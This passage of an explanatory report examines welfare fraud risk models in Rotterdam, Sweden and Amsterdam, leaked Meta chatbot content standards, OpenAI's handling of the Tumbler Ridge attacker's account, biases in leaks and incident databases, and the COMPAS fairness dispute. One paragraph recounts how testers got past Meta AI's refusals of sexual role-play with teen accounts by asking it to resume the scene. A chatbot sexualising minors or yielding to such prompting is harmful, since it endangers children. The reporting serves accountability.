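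The city paused the model in mid-2021. WIRED later linked the pause to the auditors' findings. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias, which it could not eliminate. It had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up. The city may have paused the model for both reasons. The model had been out of use for more than a year and a half when Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their investigation in March 2023.

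### How the reporters got the model

The reporters had made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a working model. The city first sent the code for training the model, a list of the variables and their importance, and its own evaluations. It supplied the trained model after about another year of negotiation.

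The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web file of charts showing how each variable was distributed. In the file's code, the reporters found rows of real data about individuals, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened", reported the disclosure to its privacy officer, and asked the reporters to delete the data. After taking legal and privacy advice, the reporters decided to keep it until they had published.

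The closest this case came to a leak was when the city accidentally sent reporters a file containing rows of data it had not agreed to release. The city fully consented to releasing the model, which mattered more. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) stresses how much depended on the accident. It also says the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, which is wrong on the reporters' own figures. The model scored about 30,000 people, and the city investigated roughly 1,000 a year.

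### Changing one trait at a time

With the model and the data, the reporters could run two kinds of test. The simpler one compared the scores of real people, such as parents and people without children. This shows which groups get higher scores but not why, because parents may also differ from other people in age or income.

For the second test, a rescoring test, the reporters made two copies of the whole dataset. They changed everybody to a man in one copy and to a woman in the other, left all other details alone, and ran both copies through the model. Any gap between a person's two scores therefore came from how the model treated gender. The reporters repeated this for all 315 variables. They counted a score as high-risk if it fell above the cut-off for the top 10% of the training data, the same 10% rule the city's own code used.

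| Trait | Comparing real people | Changing only that trait |
|---|---|---|
| Having children | Parents over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to have a high score | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

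Parents' higher scores came mostly from traits that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. The model also raised women's scores because of their gender, but something else about the women in the data, perhaps better Dutch, partly hid the effect. Changing only gender made women 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score.

The effects of age and language were larger. Age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, has said that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination based on origin.

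The reporters also changed several traits at once to build typical profiles, based on more than a dozen interviews with people the city had investigated. When they gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26% had high scores, over five times the share when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

### How far the Rotterdam results go

The tests show that the model treated these traits as signs of fraud, but not whether it was right to, because the reporters did not have the outcomes of the investigations. If young people failed to report changes more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. Even the outcomes might not settle the question, because the city had chosen many past cases from anonymous tips or from campaigns aimed at one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. A model trained on those cases could learn whom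 the city had suspected rather than who had committed fraud.

Age was by far the model's most important variable, but the training data give good reason to doubt what the model had learned about young people. People under 27 were about 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the city's contained 52.

About half the people in the training data had some irregularity on record, compared with 21% in the random checks, so the reporters' cut-off was higher than the one the city would have used. They got mostly similar results with other cut-offs and with a second, synthetic dataset. Some of their altered profiles also described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. The exact multiples are therefore less certain than the direction of the effects.

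In the city's evaluation, the model did 50% better than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found irregularities, investigators would have found them in about 32 of every 100 people the model selected, compared with 21 of every 100 selected at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who read the city's performance chart for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the improvement was small for a system that sent investigators into people's homes.

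The city could easily have caught the problem. One of the files showed that its code already contained a script to check whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city's handbook for its data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. This seems to conflict with the city's statement that internal tests had uncovered bias, unless staff ran different tests later.

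Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. It was designing a replacement but would not share the details. The Court of Audit later examined the subject again at the council's request, and Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for local government, described the court's second report as considerably milder.

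### Sweden's inspectorate and its rejected finding

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. In 2013 it introduced machine learning to choose which claims to investigate, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. An applicant with a high enough score automatically faced an investigation.

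Official bodies objected several times. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts that a government privacy committee described the practice as "citizen profiling" in 2016, and that the agency's own data protection officer questioned its legality in 2020. The most detailed criticism came in 2018 from the Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF), which supervises the agency. The ISF obtained data on the people the agency had investigated and concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected the finding, questioned the ISF's methods and kept using machine learning to select claims.

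Lighthouse Reports first asked the agency for records in October 2021. Over the next three years it sent dozens of requests with its partner newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, and went to court twice. The agency refused nearly everything, saying the information would help fraudsters. As a test, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it said they were confidential. A senior official accidentally copied a reporter into an email that read "let's hope we are done with him!"

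The reporters then asked the ISF for the data behind its 2018 report. The agency had refused to release the same dataset, but the ISF handed it over. The two newsrooms used it as the evidence for the investigation they published in November 2024, six years after the agency dismissed the ISF's audit.

### What the Swedish data showed

The dataset covers 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random. The newsroom's summary of the story wrongly describes all 6,000 or so as flagged by the algorithm. Each entry records whether investigators found a mistake in the application. The random sample is valuable because it shows how often people in each group make mistakes when no algorithm has chosen them.

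Lighthouse Reports ran several fairness tests, which eight academic experts helped to check. The first compared how often the model selected people from each group. The second compared how often it flagged people in each group who had made no mistake. The third measured precision, the share of the model's flags that were correct.

| Groups compared | How much more often the model selected the first group | How much more often it wrongly flagged people in the first group who had made no mistake | Group with the higher precision |
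|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times | Men (1.08 times) |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Foreign background (1.20 times) |
| Without and with a university degree | More than 3.3 times | More than 3 times | Without a degree (1.19 times) |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 times | More than 3 times | Below median income (1.09 times) |

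The case against the model is clearest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model flagged them more often and its flags on them were less often right. For the other three groups, the model's flags were right more often than for their comparison groups. An agency that cares most about catching mistakes could defend the model on that ground, and experts disagree about which of these measures counts as fair. But these groups' share of the flags also exceeded their share of the mistakes in the random sample. This can easily happen when an agency investigates only the highest-ranked people, because a modest difference in average risk becomes a large one at the top of the ranking.

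The multiples look alarming partly because the underlying risk was small. The scheme had 977,730 applicants in 2017, and the model selected about one in 190. In every group, most people who had made no mistake were not investigated. An investigation could delay the payments people needed for food and rent.

The analysis has other limits. The data was seven years old when the story appeared, and the agency would not release newer data. The reporters never saw the model or its inputs, so they could not repeat the rescoring tests they had run in Rotterdam or explain how the differences arose. Because they received a separate version of the data for each trait, they could not check whether, for example, women with a foreign background fared worse than other women.

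### The agency's own fairness test

The reporters also obtained a document describing a test that the agency designed after the ISF's criticism. In the first step, the agency compares each group's share of the people selected by the model with its share of a random sample. The group passes unless its share has doubled, halved, or changed by more than 30 percentage points. Only a group that fails goes to the second step, which compares its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found. If the difference is more than ten points, the agency's lawyers decide whether the agency can use the model anyway.

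When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps, only the group with higher education failed the first step, because its share had halved. That group passed the second step, so the model that the ISF had found unequal would have been allowed to run.

The reason is that the limits are wide. Men made up about 44% of the random sample, so the result for men would fail the first step only if their share of the people selected fell to 22%. At that point the agency would be investigating about 3.5 women for every man. An audit against stated criteria is only as strict as those criteria, which in this case the agency had written itself.

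The reporters also examined the agency's main reason for secrecy, the scale of fraud. The agency estimated that parents deliberately cheated it of 800 million kronor (about €69 million) a year in this scheme, but it had not established anyone's intentions. Caseworkers had checked a random sample of applications, and the agency counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud, compared with just over 6% if the cut-off had been four days. The agency would not explain its choice, again saying that the answer might help people cheat.

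The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. It would not say why, in that case, it had created a test for equal treatment. It told Computer Weekly that the system fully complied with Swedish law, and that people entitled to benefits would be paid whether or not the system had flagged them. Amnesty International (2024) called for the agency to stop using the system immediately. Amnesty had reviewed the reporters' method before publication, so its support was not an independent check.

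### What happened to the Swedish system

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason. IMY asked how the agency chose people for checks, whose data it used, and whether it had written an impact assessment.

The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using a machine learning risk profile a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November because the practice had ended, without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

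The timing suggests the inquiry contributed to the decision, but the agency gave Computer Weekly different reasons. It said it had stopped so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be reasonably accurate. The agency could use that data to check whether a parent was off work, which is better evidence of a wrong claim than the parent's education.

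The agency still uses risk profiling. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, a March 2026 report to the government, describes selection and risk profiles as an integrated part of its work. One profile now in use compares sickness benefit with the pay that employers report. A pilot combines risk-based selection with an analysis of links between people to target the 8% who the agency believes account for 80% of deliberate wrongful payments.

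The wider check on discrimination has not improved much either. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they usually did not base their preventive work on any analysis of the risks in their own decisions. According to the full Swedish text, the audit relied on a questionnaire, interviews and the agencies' documents. It did not examine individual cases or measure how much discrimination took place. GAO's first survey of face recognition used a similar method, but in the Swedish audit the agencies' own answers were enough to show how little they had looked for these risks.

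### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Rotterdam had not run its own bias script, and France's family benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam set out to avoid both mistakes with Smart Check, a model designed to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city tested the model for bias before relying on it and gave reporters access to the project. Lighthouse Reports and its partners published their account in June 2025.

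The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned, and the gap shrank in their tests. When the city tried the corrected model on new applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city dropped the project.

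Reweighting balances a model's errors among the people in the old records, who may differ from new applicants. In Rotterdam's records, for example, the share of irregularities was more than twice what random checks found. Correcting for one trait can also shift errors onto people who differ in another. Amsterdam discovered this only because it tested the model again under real conditions, which a single audit before launch would not have done.

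Amsterdam's officials had found the bias in Smart Check themselves, and the city had already abandoned the model when the story appeared. The reporters added a detailed public record of the failed attempt, which public bodies seldom publish. Other cities considering a similar model can learn from it that Rotterdam's difficulty in removing bias was not simply the result of carelessness.

### What the auditors knew and what the reporters added

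In Rotterdam, auditors had established that the city was using the model without proper safeguards and that its results might be biased. Reporters had the working model, so they could run rescoring tests to measure the bias and identify the groups affected, including young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch. The auditors had a right to see the city's files and could have run the same tests, but their published summary reports a risk of bias and gives no measurement of it.

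The Swedish inspectorate, ISF, had gone further because it had the outcomes of investigations and had published results for different groups. Reporters added more tests, including a count of people wrongly flagged, and put the data and code online so that others could check their work. They also brought the finding to IMY, a regulator with power over the agency's use of personal data. The agency had kept using the model after ISF's report. Seven months after the news story, IMY demanded answers, and within weeks the model was out of use.

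Public attention helped less in Rotterdam than in Sweden. The Rotterdam audit had already drawn national coverage, and the city had paused the model long before WIRED reported on it. The difference is probably that Rotterdam's executive accepted its auditors' advice, while the Swedish agency rejected its inspectorate's.

The Swedish reporters also needed the audit. They had spent three years asking the agency for data and received almost none. The ISF could supply it only because it had used its position as a supervisor to collect that data. The reporters' analysis covers 2017 because the ISF had examined that year, and the agency's refusals kept them from testing any later version of the model.

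## What did leaked documents reveal about chatbot companies' own safety rules?

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency judged its model with a fairness test it had written itself. Chatbot companies also write their own rules for what their chatbots may say and decide what to do about users who seem dangerous, and they usually publish only a general account of both. In August 2025 a leaked document showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In February 2026 insiders revealed that OpenAI staff had argued over whether to tell police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people.

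### Meta's standards

On 14 August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on the company's platforms. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

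Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One reply listed as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its response to the contents varied.

| What the standards allowed | Meta's response |
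|---|---|
| Flirting and romantic role-play with children | Removed the passages and called the examples "erroneous" |
| A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | No comment |
| A false story about a living British royal's health, with a disclaimer | No comment |
| Images of adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked | No comment |

Meta removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and Meta declined to release the updated document.

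The standards included a caveat that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They set a minimum, so the document does not show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children. Stone also said that Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, though he acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. An earlier investigation had found that Meta deliberately loosened its rules on romance, which makes it less likely that a few bad examples got into a very long document without its approvers noticing.

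### What reporters had already found by testing

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), also by Horwitz, appeared in April. After hearing about concerns inside Meta, the newspaper held hundreds of test conversations with the chatbots, posing as users of different ages. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. The chatbot often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

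Meta called the testing manipulative and said the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Even so, it stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play.

Employees told the newspaper how Meta's rules had changed. At a hacker conference in 2023, competitors found Meta's chatbot much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, thought the team was playing it too safe. Meta made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play, although staff warned that this would give under-age users access to that content. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

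Parents could not have learned any of this from Meta's public guide to its AI tools. According to The Wall Street Journal, the guide described the tools as "available to everyone" and mentioned guidelines on what a model "can and cannot produce", but left out companionship and romantic role-play.

The leaked standards made it much harder to blame the problem on testers who had manipulated the chatbots, because Meta's written rules allowed romantic conversation with a child. But the standards do not explain the graphic scenes with 13-year-olds that the newspaper also found, which apparently broke the rules. One employee had warned in an internal note that the AI would "violate its rules" within a few prompts even if a user claimed to be 13.

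### Why a model test would miss a bad rule

Testers check a chatbot's behaviour by sending it prompts and marking each reply against a set of criteria. If the criteria are the company's own standards, any reply they permit will pass.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot in 1,000 conversations with users who say they are 14. The chatbot turns romantic in 200 of them, and 20 of those become sexually explicit. If the company's rules forbid only explicit content, 20 conversations fail and the chatbot scores 98%. If the rules also forbid romance, 200 fail and it scores 80%. A reader who sees only the 98% score can't tell that the rules allowed the chatbot to flirt with a 14-year-old.

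An outsider who brings stricter criteria can find the behaviour, as the newspaper did, but can't tell from the replies whether the company intended it. A chatbot that breaks a good rule needs better training or filters, but if the rule itself is bad, better training could make things worse by making the chatbot follow it more reliably.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that documents like Meta's are some of the best evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta had kept its document confidential, but wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions.

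### The response to the Meta leak

Some officials had acted before the leak. Three days after the newspaper published its tests, a letter to Zuckerberg released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025) criticised Meta's decision to loosen its guidelines. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published another letter about Meta's AI personas in May. A Senate inquiry followed in the same month as the Reuters report.

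In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Meta, Instagram, OpenAI and four other companies to provide information about their chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children, approve characters and enforce their own rules. The last two questions concern company decisions, which testing a chatbot would not reveal. However, the orders were for a study, which the agency can conduct without pursuing any specific enforcement action, as Lennett (2025) noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*.

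Meta and OpenAI strengthened their age checks, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In August 2026 Meta also settled with US states over children's safety, for $18 billion according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. But that case was about social media, so the settlement is at most an indirect response to the chatbot rules.

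### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five students at the local school.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI had known about the suspect's ChatGPT account since June 2025. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and an automated system flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

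The newspaper attributed the debate to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral and had banned the account. Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) reports that the company said it did not make the referral because it had not identified credible or imminent planning. The public learned about the account from the newspaper, but investigators did not need its report because OpenAI had contacted the police itself after the attack.

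Accounts differ on who made the decision. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the newspaper's report, the group of staff decided not to alert the authorities. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. But according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the story.

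It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police already knew the attacker, had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns. OpenAI also had a reason for its high threshold, because an unnecessary police visit can distress a user and their family and intrudes on private conversations.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

Two weeks after the attack, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria for referring users to police "several months ago". She said a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before staff could refer them. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the banned user if it discovered the account today.

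If the new criteria were already in force in the months before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones, and might then have reported this account in time. The letter does not mention any such review. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the criteria had changed, and the company did not answer.

O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

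In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) publicly described how its review process should work. Software flags a conversation, trained staff review it in context, and the most serious cases get a deeper investigation before the company decides whether to tell police. The page gives no figures for how many cases staff handle or how often they disagree. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

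### Auditing the model and auditing the company

The two cases involved four separate failures or disputed decisions, and a technical test could have caught only some of them.

| What happened | Could a technical test have found it? | What would an auditor of the company's decisions need? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots broke the company's rules | Yes | Internal test results and staff warnings |
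| Meta's rules allowed romance with children | The behaviour, but not the policy behind it | The rules and the record of who approved them |
| OpenAI missed the attacker's second account | Probably | Records of banned users who came back |
| OpenAI did not refer the first account to police | No | The criteria, the chats and the record of the debate |

In the last case, the software flagged the account as it was designed to, and a test of the detection system would have counted that as a success. People then made the disputed decision, using criteria the company had written. Meta's approval process also worked as designed, since several departments read and approved the standards.

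An auditor could examine OpenAI's decisions by taking a random sample of accounts it banned for violent content and asking outside experts which ones they would have referred to police. The experts should not know what the users went on to do, because the Tumbler Ridge decision looks much worse in hindsight than it may have in June 2025. The auditor would then compare the experts' answers with OpenAI's decisions and speak privately to staff who had disagreed with those decisions. The independent audits proposed for AI developers would catch cases like these only if auditors had that kind of access.

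The audit would have to count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that the better response to Tumbler Ridge was more openness about how companies make these decisions, not more reports to the police. A case in Brazil shows how a referral can affect the person reported. OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI supplied only his side of the conversation.

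OpenAI has resisted some outside scrutiny. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner asked in February for OpenAI's policies and the record of the attacker's conversations, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026). The commissioner is mainly investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour, so even full compliance might not show who decided against calling the police.

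Lawsuits may bring out more internal records. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging mainly that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints rely partly on whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that the company should have known of the dangers.

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or any other particular measure.

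## How far can leaks and investigative reporting be trusted?

Meta and OpenAI both confirmed the central facts that reporters had obtained about their internal rules and decisions, and there is good evidence that most of the leaked files in the other cases were genuine too. But a genuine file can still mislead readers about how common a practice is or whether it continues. Reporters who run their own statistical tests avoid some of these problems, though experts can dispute even a careful test for years.

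### Which organisations leak

Leaks come from places where an insider is unhappy enough to take a risk, or where someone has protected a server badly. This can make misuse look more common than it is. Suppose 100 police forces use the same software and 20 of them misuse it. Misuse upsets people, so insiders leak from half of those 20 forces, but from only one in 40 of the rest. Reporters receive 12 leaks, and 10 of them (83%) show misuse, although the true rate is 20%. Nobody could work out the true rate from the leaks without knowing how likely insiders at each kind of force were to leak.

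Hacked and unprotected servers introduce a different bias, because they expose organisations with weak computer security, which may have little to do with how those organisations treat people. An abusive agency with loyal staff and good security may never appear in a leak.

A single leak can be nearly complete on the subject it covers. Reporters could count the public bodies in Clearview's logs, for example, but the logs contained nothing about how police used rival products.

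Researchers who count AI harms have a similar problem, because public incident databases rely mainly on news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They warn that news outlets favour surprising or controversial cases, that contributors submit only a small fraction of what the media report, and that almost all submitted reports are in English. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%.

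Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers get through most easily. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in another database, AIAAIC, were in the United States. Slow harms are less likely to get through. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. None of the incidents it studied included the child's own account.

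Even so, press reports are often the only public record. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had not disclosed either before the incident or in its next filing, and companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 (1.7%). The filings omitted the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures and 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and harms to the public may never cost a company anything.

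### Counts without a denominator

A rising number of reported incidents may mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that reporters are paying more attention. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how many times harm could have occurred.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate one for conversations in which Americans turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but six of the 12 were safety tests or broader stories about chatbots rather than individual cases. The sixfold rise does not by itself show that chatbots became six times as dangerous.

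The estimated number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. But the estimated total number of conversations about self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Chatbots had apparently become safer per conversation while total harm grew.

These figures are rough, because they apply OpenAI's published data about ChatGPT to all chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they found only a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. This estimate is still more informative than the incident counts.

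Press attention can mislead even in aviation, which has better records than AI. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news coverage per fatal accident increased between 1996 and 2017, even as accidents became rarer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects public interest in AI to increase the number of incident reports, but says individual failures may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect.

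### When the evidence dates from

A leaked file records one moment, and readers may learn of it years later. The Xinjiang bulletins describe June 2017, but they appeared in November 2019, when the camps were already changing. Publication can also make a file out of date, as with Meta's rules about children and, reportedly, Unit 8200's recordings on Azure. A leaker can pass on a rule without the later memo that withdrew it, perhaps without knowing the memo exists.

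Dates in incident databases can also be misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents, and had to use the database's date for the rest. The OECD's database automatically groups news articles over a rolling four-day period. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about the same event often appear months or years apart, so one event can become several entries. A rise in one year's count may therefore partly reflect coverage of lawsuits over earlier harms.

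### Unnamed witnesses and shared experts

Readers of an anonymous account have to trust the reporter's judgement of who the source is and how they know what they claim. First-hand knowledge matters a great deal, and the six officers who described Lavender had themselves used AI to choose targets. The Wall Street Journal attributed its account of OpenAI's internal debate to people "familiar with the matter", which could mean people who were present or colleagues who heard about it afterwards.

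Insiders often speak because they have a grievance, but a resentful source may still be telling the truth. The bigger danger is that the source leaves out facts that favour the organisation. Reporters can reduce this risk by asking for documents, finding witnesses with different loyalties and putting specific claims to the organisation.

Several accounts of one story may also rest on the same few witnesses, as with the Guardian's Lavender article and British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI. Counting each account separately would overstate the evidence.

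Expert opinion can spread in the same way. Few people can interpret leaked files from the Chinese police or the Iranian security services, so newsrooms tend to rely on a handful of specialists. Recorded Future's judgement about FindFace in Iran, for example, relied partly on one researcher's assumption. Publishing the documents would let other specialists disagree. Checks that need little expertise also help, such as Human Rights Watch's phone call to a relative of a woman on the Aksu List.

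### Danger to sources and to people in the files

The person who handed BuzzFeed News the Clearview logs feared retribution, and the Israeli military began looking for leakers after the release of NAZA. To protect sources, reporters may have to leave out their rank, dates of service or exact words, details that readers need to judge the account. The people in the greatest danger are also the least likely to come forward.

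People named in a leaked file had no say in the leak. The Aksu List, for example, names detainees and often refers to their relatives. Publishing it in full would help outsiders check it, but could expose families to reprisals or brand innocent people as extremists. Withholding names, as Human Rights Watch did with "Ms T", is usually right, but outsiders must then rely on the organisation that holds the list.

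### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

ProPublica avoided many of these problems when it tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. It used public records and no anonymous sources, and it put its data online. Experts still disagree about what the results show.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. In response to a records request, the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, released the scores of 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They treated scores of 5 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk". The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

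Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

The vendor, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, analysed the same data. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It measured fairness by how often defendants with a higher-risk rating went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that rating did, so the rating was right at nearly the same rate for both groups.

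Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both results could hold at once. The explanation involves four quantities, each of which describes one group of defendants:

- p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score rates as higher risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but whom the score rates as low risk.
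- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated as higher risk who go on to reoffend.

Simple counting ties them together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If half of 1,000 defendants reoffend and the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, it correctly flags 65% of the 500 reoffenders, or 325 people. Those 325 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 217 people who do not reoffend, or 43% of the 500 in that group.

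If 400 people in a second group of 1,000 reoffend, and PPV and FNR stay the same, the score correctly flags 260 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 others, or 29%. The score is equally reliable for both groups by the vendor's measure, but people in the first group who don't reoffend are about one and a half times as likely to get a higher-risk rating as those in the second.

When reoffending rates differ between groups, a score with equal PPV cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it makes no mistakes. It could equalise one of them, but lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29% with the same PPV would mean missing about 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%.

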